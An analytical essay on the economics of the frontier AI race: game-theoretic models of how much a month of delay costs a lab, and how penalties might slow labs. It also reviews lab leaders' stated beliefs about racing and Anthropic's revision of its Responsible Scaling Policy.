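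Copying also pushes prices down. The first lab to offer a capability can no longer charge much extra for it once several others match it, including Chinese labs that give away their models' weights. Users of an AI model gain little from other people using the same one, so they can leave it more easily than they could a social network. Lower prices reduce margins, and in PitchBook's analysis, Anthropic's fair value would drop by 70% to 81% if its gross margin fell below 35%.

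Anthropic's results in the summer of 2026 are a small piece of evidence that the AI market is not winner-take-all. Its revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters, after more than doubling in the quarter before. The Straits Times attributed the slowdown to fierce competition from OpenAI and to cheaper models, many of them Chinese, and Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models had gone through a weak period. In a winner-take-all market, a lab that fell behind would have lost most of its customers, but Anthropic had its best quarter yet. The present market is at most winner-take-most, and several labs are doing well in it at once.

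This might not persuade someone who expects recursive self-improvement. Rivals learned from o1 because OpenAI sold access to it, and outsiders can distill only a model they can use. A lab that kept its best system for its own research would give competitors much less to copy. They could still poach its staff or steal its files, but catching up might take much longer than the four months DeepSeek needed.

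There are good reasons to doubt that self-improvement will go so far. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips, factories and electricity as the final limits. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. Writing eight times as much code also doesn't mean making eight times as much progress, since an experiment that needs ten thousand chips for a month still needs them however quickly someone writes the program. But these arguments are about the future, so a lab leader can reject them without ignoring anything that has already happened.

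Arbel and Tokson also object that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended, in a sense, with the Moon landing, but AI companies and countries will keep improving their systems with no obvious place to stop. This objection is persuasive for countries, but a company can lose by going bankrupt, whether or not anyone ever wins. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments may therefore fear falling behind even if it has no hope of permanent victory.

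### Three stakes for one lab

The evidence doesn't settle which of these futures will happen, and leaders at different labs probably disagree. The calculations below use three values for the prize to a single leading lab, in today's money.

| Stake | What the lab expects | How the payoff is divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Low: $250 billion** | AI becomes a large but ordinary industry with thin margins | Several labs share it |
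| **Middle: $1.5 trillion** | AI grows about as fast as investors hope | Winner-take-most |
| **High: $10 trillion** | AI takes over a noticeable share of the world's work | Winner-take-all |

The low stake comes from PitchBook's warning. Taking 70% to 81% off $965 billion leaves between about $180 billion and $290 billion.

The middle stake is $1.5 trillion, the valuation at which Anthropic's new shareholders bought in November. It lies between OpenAI's latest valuation and Anthropic's valuation after one day of trading. Using it means assuming that the lab's managers see the future roughly as investors do. They may not, since people who expect an AI to train its successor by 2028 should think the shares are cheap.

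The high stake is a one-in-three chance of a $30 trillion prize, with nothing for the losers. A company valued at twenty times its annual profit would have to earn $1.5 trillion a year to be worth that much. That profit is about 2.5% of the very roughly $60 trillion a year that people worldwide earn from their work. The high stake is an assumption about what a confident lab leader might believe, not a forecast. A leader who expected AI to do most of the world's work could defend a much larger figure.

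The table leaves out the civilisational prize because leaders who hold the race belief might refuse a demand at any of the three stakes. For a lab that mainly wants the money, 1% of the stake is worth $2.5 billion in the low case and $100 billion in the high case. A boycott that cost the lab $10 billion would therefore hurt it more than a 1% loss of position in the low case, but far less in the high case.

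## Calculate what a month of delay costs a racing lab

Nobody can observe what share of its stake a lab loses by arriving one month after its rivals, because no lab has yet won or lost the race. Any figure therefore has to come from a model. The available models are very simple, but they show which assumptions make that loss large.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

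How much a team minds losing depends on its "enmity" towards the others. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, then cutting safety a little improves a team's chances but makes its victory more dangerous. The two effects balance at

*safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams)*

where μ is the highest skill a team can have, on the same scale as safety. (If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.) A large μ means that skill mostly decides the race, so skipping precautions gains little. With three teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. Halving the enmity halves that chance, while raising the number of teams to five increases it to 80%.

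If all three teams can see one another's skill, the chance of disaster rises to 75%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions. The leader's safety level is then its lead in skill divided by its enmity.

The gap between winning and losing is what matters in this model. But the teams choose only once and nobody can be a month late, so we can't use the model to calculate the loss from a month's delay.

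### A race with dates

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. The period lasts 18 months at a share of 50% and 22.1 months at 25%. The difference is only about four months because a slower lab reaches the later stages with more computing power.

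Each lab tries to maximise

*payoff = exp(−H) × exp(−r × T) × (p × Π + B)*

The first factor, exp(−*H*), is the chance that no catastrophe happens. It means *e* (about 2.718) to the power of −*H*, where *H* is the total hazard from all three labs over the takeoff period. *H* includes all three because a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. An *H* of 1.39, for example, leaves a 25% chance of survival.

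The second factor discounts money that comes later, where *T* is the number of months the lab takes and *r* is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. The third factor is the stake. Every lab that survives has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize, *Π*. The lab's chance of winning the prize is *p*.

Gan sets the prize at three times *B*. For three evenly matched labs, a $1 trillion stake is then a $500 billion business plus a one-in-three chance of a $1.5 trillion prize. The winner ends up with $2 trillion and each loser with $500 billion, so the race is winner-take-most. The prize's share of the three labs' combined value, called π, is one half.

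A lab's chance of winning depends on when it arrives, through a formula that economists call a logit contest:

*p = exp(−κ × T) / (the sum of exp(−κ × T) for all the labs)*

A lab's chance of winning depends only on the differences between arrival dates, so if every lab is a month late, nobody's chances change. The parameter κ sets how much a head start helps. At zero, the winner is random regardless of who arrives first, and at very high values the first lab to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08 and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrived a year ahead of two rivals that arrived together would win only 55% of the time, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model.

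### The price of a month

Suppose one of three level labs arrives a month late. Its chance of winning falls by κ × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.67 percentage points. On a $1.5 trillion prize, that is a loss of $25 billion. Waiting another month for the money costs 0.25% of the stake, or $2.5 billion. The total is $27.5 billion, which is 2.75% of a $1 trillion stake. For any number of labs, *N*,

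*price of a month = r + κ × (N − 1) × π / N*

If all three labs arrive a month late, each loses only the $2.5 billion. About nine-tenths of the loss to a lab that delays alone therefore comes from falling behind the others, and a rule that delayed all three equally would remove that part.

Lifland expected Anthropic to lose two or three days by its six-week postponement. At the middle stake of $1.5 trillion, that would cost Anthropic between $2.7 billion and $4.1 billion. Losing all six weeks would cost it about $57 billion.

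### When a lab would wait anyway

Delay also gives safety research more time. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the drop in total hazard *H* when all the labs take one month longer. In his main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But a slower lab also spends more months with each dangerous model. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative, and slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely.

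A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, so an extra month raises its payoff by about *V*/3. The same month costs it 2.75%. It will therefore wait only if *V* is at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. The labs keep speeding up until they reach the point where

*V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

Under a common rule, the labs would count the whole of *V* and lose only *r*, so they would accept a month of delay whenever *V* is at least 0.25%. The threshold for a racing lab is 33 times as high.

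These percentages measure hazard, not the probability of catastrophe. When that probability is 75%, a racing lab will take an extra month on its own only if doing so lowers the probability to 74.3% or less. Under a rule that applied to every lab, they would all take the extra month if it lowered the probability to 74.94%.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits cuts the research share to 0.06%, close to a halt. The takeoff then lasts 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the labs chose separately but speed had no effect on who won the prize, the takeoff would last 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe.

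Labs race both because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores most of the hazard it creates. Each problem makes the other worse, so no single percentage describes the contest's share of the danger. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but it would close only the last 39% if the labs already counted all the hazard from their own research.

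### A penalty for arriving early

Gan doesn't study pressure campaigns, but it is easy to add one to his equations. Suppose that customers, staff or officials could make every lab lose a share *c* of its stake for each month that it finishes before a set date. Finishing a month sooner is then worth 2.75% − *c* to the lab, and the racing condition becomes

*V = 8.25% − 3c*

With a penalty of 1.25% a month, the hurdle is 4.5%, the same as in Gan's calculation for a contest half as decisive (a κ of 0.0375). In that calculation, labs use 8% of their computing power for research and the takeoff period lasts 29.4 months. The research share depends only on the hurdle, so the penalty should slow labs to the same pace. With a penalty of 2.5%, the hurdle is 0.75%, the same as with no contest, and the takeoff period lasts 55 months.

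The penalties in the table below come from this extension. The outcomes are those Gan gives for the same hurdles.

| Penalty per month early | On a $1 trillion stake | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.47% | $4.7 billion | 6.83% | 25% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 1.25% | $12.5 billion | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
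| 2.5% | $25 billion | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.67% | $26.7 billion | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The calculation works only if the penalty stops at the date the campaign wants. If a lab kept gaining from every month of delay after that date, then at the larger penalties it could do better by dropping out of the race and collecting that gain for years.

Labs that keep to the date lose nothing, so the threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but only if labs believe it. A lab that defied the 1.25% penalty and finished in 18 months would be more than 11 months early and would lose about 13% of its stake, or $130 billion out of $1 trillion.

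Johnston worried that a campaign would need to threaten an absurd sum before an AI lab gave in. The second row of the table gives slightly more reason for hope. A racing lab has already sped up until the last month it saved was barely worth the danger, so even a fairly small penalty on speed slows it somewhat. Still, $4.7 billion a month is large by the standards of ordinary campaigns, and the penalty has to apply to every lab. Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

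### Losses that don't depend on speed

Now suppose a boycott costs every lab 10% of its $1 trillion stake, or $100 billion, whatever the lab does next. This multiplies the payoff by 0.9 at every speed, so the best speed doesn't change and each lab races as fast as before. A penalty of $4.7 billion for each month early would have slowed each lab by four months.

Losing a fixed sum could even make a lab slightly keener to race. If a lab's $500 billion business loses $100 billion, the lab has less to lose in a catastrophe, while the prize is unchanged. Arriving a month late still costs it $25 billion in lost chances, but its stake is now $900 billion, so the cost of a month's delay rises from 2.75% to about 3%.

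Bova, Müller and Harack found something similar when they extended the model by Armstrong and colleagues in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away much of any enormous profit. Suppose the winner has promised half the prize to charity. If the developers thought the charities worthless, the promise would halve the payoffs of the winner and the losers, and nobody would take more care. If they valued the charities as much as their own profits, losing would hurt half as much, and the leader would be twice as safe, up to complete safety.

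The same cancellation can apply to the catastrophe itself. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, where the first to deploy a powerful AI takes nearly everything and a failure ruins both. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, the prize is $1 trillion, deployment costs $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $5 trillion. The player who deploys first expects to lose $1.5 trillion and the one who waits expects to lose $2 trillion, so both hurry. Making the catastrophe worse adds the same amount to both losses, so deploying first is still the better choice. Tan concludes that smaller disasters serving as "warning shots" wouldn't stop the race either. Making the deployer alone liable for the damage or sharing the prize could stop it.

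The labs in Gan's model do respond to danger, because a lab that slows down reduces the total hazard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that low risk sustains racing and high risk rules it out. But in Tan's model, a player who waits only lets the other take the same gamble. The models therefore differ on whether a rival would take the same risk anyway, and the race belief rests partly on the claim that it would.

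A single large loss can sometimes be useful. If a boycott ends when the lab accepts a delay, the loss depends on speed, and the concession test applies as usual. A big enough loss might also leave a lab unable to pay for chips. Gan leaves out this possibility by assuming that computing power keeps growing regardless of a lab's finances.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and he didn't measure any of them at a real lab. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumes the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then chooses the κ that makes that share the labs' best choice.

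The cost of a month's delay is thus inferred from labs' willingness to race despite the danger. If labs would race this fast knowing that the chance of catastrophe was 75%, they must have a great deal to gain from speed. Labs that thought the chance was smaller would race this fast for a smaller gain. Gan also fits the model to a 25% chance, where the hurdle is only 1.7%. Dividing by three gives a cost of about 0.57% a month, or $5.7 billion on a $1 trillion stake. A one-year lead then improves a lab's odds against a rival by only 12%, and the penalty that cancels the contest falls from 2.5% a month to about 0.33%.

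Safer AI does not by itself reduce what a lab loses from a month of delay, because the formula for that loss has no hazard term. The loss falls here only because Gan lowers κ to keep the research share at 50%. Someone with separate evidence that κ was 0.075 would leave the loss at 2.75% and expect labs to race even harder.

The method stops working when the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. Labs would then put more than half their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on the prize, so we couldn't infer the value of a head start from their haste. This is a serious limit, because surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median estimates of 5% to 10%. The fit also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

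The loss from a month of delay depends strongly on κ. Doubling κ alone makes the loss 5.25%, and halving it makes the loss 1.5%. With κ doubled, labs spend 95% of their computing power on research, the most the model allows, and finish in 14.6 months with an 81% chance of catastrophe. The loss is also 5.25% if κ stays at 0.075 but the losers get nothing.

Adding labs makes each one less willing to wait, mainly because each counts a smaller part of the danger. This raises the hurdle for waiting from 5% with two labs to 10.6% with four. The loss from a month of delay changes much less, from 2.5% with two labs to 2.75% with three and 2.66% with four. Two labs would take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would race at maximum speed.

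These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry is at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own hazard, the labs may slow down as their number grows, though the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the number of firms in its model passes a critical level, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

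The table below applies three of these prices to the low, middle and high stakes from the previous section.

| Stake | 0.57% a month | 2.75% a month | 5.25% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low: $250 billion** | $1.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $13 billion |
| **Middle: $1.5 trillion** | $8.6 billion | $41 billion | $79 billion |
| **High: $10 trillion** | $57 billion | $275 billion | $525 billion |

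The low stake, which assumes a shared market, fits best with a low price, and the winner-take-all stake fits best with the highest price. A month of delay could therefore cost a lab from about $1 billion to more than $500 billion, depending on what its leaders expect. The 2.75% figure is a reasonable starting point, but a campaign plan that works only at exactly that price is a poor one.

### Do people race like this?

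The labs in these models weigh the danger of every extra month against the gain, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people recruited online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

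Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices they had made. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The experiment builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). When the prize is large and near, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, unsafe players take over if the risk is below 78%. Above 33%, everyone would do better if all played safe. If the model is right, people should take far fewer risks at 90% than at 60%.

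Players facing a 60% risk and those facing a 90% risk both chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. Players facing a 10% risk chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others. Players who had picked riskier gambles beforehand were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions about the 60% and 90% groups and about the gambles, and the data supported neither.

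Players reacted much more strongly to each other. When a rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about twice as high. This finding is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it only after their main predictions had failed. But it appears in every version of their analysis that includes the rival's last move.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

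People seem to match a rival's risks, as race models suggest, but they may respond to the size of the danger much less precisely than Gan's labs do. If lab leaders are similar, a penalty may slow them less smoothly than the table of penalties implies, and their rivals' actions may matter more. The experiment can't show that competition itself causes risk-taking, because every player had a rival. It also didn't include the risk of a shared catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the winner.

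In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later had AI models play the game, with up to five players in a race. Unsafe play did not steadily rise or fall as the number of players grew, but this is poor evidence about companies because models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race. The human players are a better guide to how people at a lab might behave, although they were playing for £2 and did not believe that the world would be in danger if the other player won.

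## Find out what the lab's leaders believe about the race

Several people who run frontier labs do believe that the world would be in danger if the wrong competitor won, and some have put it in writing. Their version of the race belief usually combines four claims:

- Transformative AI is coming soon, whatever one lab does.
- The world would be worse off if a rival built it first.
- Our own lab is more careful than its rivals.
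- A lab at the frontier can influence rules and norms, and would lose that influence by falling behind.

A leader can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone who thinks the technology is inevitable but sees nothing special in their own lab would lose only money and prestige by slowing down. Someone who trusts their own lab most but thinks its example might persuade others to stop has a reason to try stopping. The belief about influence requires less speed than the others, because governments may also listen to a lab in second place. Any of the four beliefs can make a leader refuse a demand, whether or not it is true.

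### OpenAI, from 2015 to the G7

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces an email that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the whole world, and OpenAI launched that December.

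Google owned DeepMind, and Musk distrusted its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk writing that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Internal Tech Emails. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.)

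The founders also had a plan for being more careful than Google. Emails later published by OpenAI show that in November 2015 Altman proposed requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, seems to have cared less about beating anyone. In *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, he hopes to enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

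These emails are better evidence of belief than a speech would be, because nobody wrote them for customers or regulators. But Altman was trying to win over a rich backer who distrusted Google, so he had a reason to bring Google up.

OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have influence, because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised to stop competing and help if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, which it would have had no reason to promise if it only wanted to win the race.

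Altman still seems to think the technology is inevitable. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had already started. He has been less consistent about who should control it. At a later meeting, he told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*. At the same meeting, Amodei called for a US-led coalition of democracies to control access to AI and isolate adversaries such as China. Altman rejected that, arguing that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty". This is very different from hoping that somebody would get there before Google, though a speech to heads of government may reveal less than a private email.

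### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis discussed the race on stage in Davos, and the World Economic Forum later released the conversation as a podcast. Amodei guessed that AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. Hassabis expected it to take five to ten years. He said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could prepare, but that it would need some coordination.

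Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator said he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the race would come down to him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

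In that answer, Amodei feared that China would win, and he didn't suggest that a win for Google would be a disaster. He had taken a similar position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposing that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and turn it into "a durable advantage" (quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*). If China is his only concern, an agreement among the Western labs and strict chip controls should together remove most of his objection to slowing down.

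But Anthropic has also worried about falling behind other companies. According to Nonzero, it told investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Someone who believes that will fear even a short delay, because they will think a company that falls behind can't recover.

Hassabis went further than Amodei that week. A Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company in the world were willing to join. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. Nonzero objected that this is easy to say when nobody expects the condition to be met.

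Still, Hassabis has been fairly consistent. He refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, because the signatories could not have stopped anyone else. He also feared that a long pause could backfire, since chips would keep improving and a lone programmer might then have the power of a data centre at home. Shortly before Davos, he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that slower progress "may be a good thing".

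Hassabis thinks the technology is coming unless everyone agrees to wait. In these interviews he did not argue that Google DeepMind should win. His view gives him a reason to refuse a pause by one lab, but no reason to oppose a rule that applies to every lab.

Many people who work at the labs take a similar position. On 28 July 2026, Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, joined more than 1,290 employees of four labs in signing an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). The signatories wanted Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development but, according to Fortune (2026), did not ask any company to slow down yet.

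### xAI and Meta

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and wrote that December that humanity's future was, unfortunately, in Hassabis's hands. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. Four months later he unveiled his own lab, xAI, and said he would pause the technology if he could, but since that wasn't realistic, he would try to build it well. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he thought AI would probably be good for humanity, and even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

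This is mostly the claim that AI is inevitable, with only a mild hope that xAI will do better than others. A leader who thinks this way may be hard to frighten with warnings of catastrophe, because he has already considered it and carried on.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also thinks the technology is close. In an open letter in July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was in sight. He said Meta would give people a superintelligence of their own, while other companies wanted to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work. He objected that those companies would concentrate power, and did not rest his case on Meta being more careful. Meta employees also signed the July 2026 letter, but their signatures are weak evidence of what Zuckerberg believes.

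### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic has explained its reasoning in the most detail, because it had made a promise that it later dropped. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic tested its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could not provide them, or a stopgap that worked as well, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

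A footnote allowed an exception. If another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the existing danger. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this exception had grown since the first version in 2023, which covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

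On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced all this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy has two lists, one of what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop government hackers moved to the industry list. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, and now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

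Anthropic gave a collective-action problem as its reason. The danger depends on what all developers do, so one lab's caution may not reduce it. If a single developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the company argued, the least careful ones "would set the pace". A responsible lab that had dropped back could then do less useful work on safety and less good for the public. It added that this situation had not arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument contains most of the race belief: that the others will not stop, that they are less careful, that Anthropic is one of the responsible developers, and that it has to stay near the front to do any good.

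Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported the quote.

The rivals in this argument are other companies, whereas in Davos a month earlier Amodei had blamed China. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, because a federal law could bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI but not a lab in Beijing.

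### Critics and defenders of the change

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and claimed credit for having called it empty. One reader of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. Mowshowitz treated the issue as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned several earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

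Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied to such critics the day it came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he stressed was his own view, he conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone if it had to, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that." He added that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that the exception for careless competitors had been there from the start. A commenter on the LessWrong copy was not convinced. An early description of such policies had promised to delay development "if needed", and he thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

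Karnofsky did not defend the change as a sad necessity. He thought the old promise was doing harm, for several reasons.

Karnofsky argued that a pause would not have alerted others to the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were of little help to would-be weapon makers. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a long period like this, in which a lab can't show that its AI is safe and can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. A lab that paused during that time would look "deluded and over-alarmist", he wrote, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

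He also denied that the race was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. He thought some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity, but declined to name them. He argued that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, so a lab that wants everyone to slow down should try to stay ahead until the others agree.

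Karnofsky's most interesting argument doesn't depend on assumptions about rivals. The next level of safeguards would have required security against state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, potentially for years. Anthropic therefore knew that declaring a model dangerous enough to need those safeguards would do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not that capable. He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make one.

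Any promise to stop when a test goes badly has this problem if the company making the promise also runs the test. But dropping the promise may not have been the best solution. Anthropic could have given the tests to someone else, although Karnofsky thought suitable outsiders were hard to find.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came round to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. They also liked the new Risk Reports, in which the company has to explain every three to six months how dangerous its models are and why it is carrying on. But they thought a pause would have been a more convincing warning than a report, and they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that if only strong regulation can solve the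 problem, as Anthropic's own reasoning implies, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

Anthropic has since tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in another. In April it said that it might still pause in cases the policy doesn't list, and it gave the trust that helps choose its directors the power to ask for an outside review of any Risk Report. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see a completely uncensored report, and now requires that at least 200 employees see one.

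### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. The table below follows the appendix's wording, and its last row describes the case that the appendix leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
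| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

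The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI has automated the research. In July Anthropic added that the second test is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore be doing a lot of a lab's research before either promise applied.

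Even then, the conditions would be hard to meet. Amodei has described the leading US labs as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would be unlikely to have clear evidence that it was far ahead. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor is careful, so a single reckless lab would release Anthropic from it. The promise would also cause a delay only if Anthropic were less safe than its rivals, and the company expects to lead the industry on safety.

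Karnofsky did not expect much from these promises either. Labs know little about one another's safety measures, or even about the models their rivals use internally, and he didn't want to commit Anthropic to a costly pause based on guesses. He described this part of the policy as a signal of intentions, with small benefits and drawbacks.

The fourth row roughly describes the industry now. Anthropic can still choose to wait in that situation, but campaigners can't point to a promise that requires it to.

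### How the beliefs enter the concession test

A leader who holds the race belief sees a further downside to complying, one that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. To see how large it might be, imagine a leader who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe and is deciding whether to wait one month.

The month allows more safety work, which helps if the lab goes on to win. But it also makes the lab less likely to win, which is bad if a rival's AI would be more dangerous. If the delay has no effect on how careful the rivals are, the leader should accept it when

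*chance of winning × fall in own risk > fall in chance of winning × extra risk if a rival wins*

In Gan's model, a lab in a close race with two others has a one-in-three chance of winning, and arriving a month late lowers that chance by about 1.67 percentage points. Suppose the lab's leader thinks a rival's AI would be 10 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile only if an extra month of safety work makes the lab's own AI at least half a percentage point safer. If the leader thinks the difference is 30 points, the month has to make it at least 1.5 points safer. A leader who thinks all the labs are equally dangerous should wait if the month makes the lab's AI any safer.

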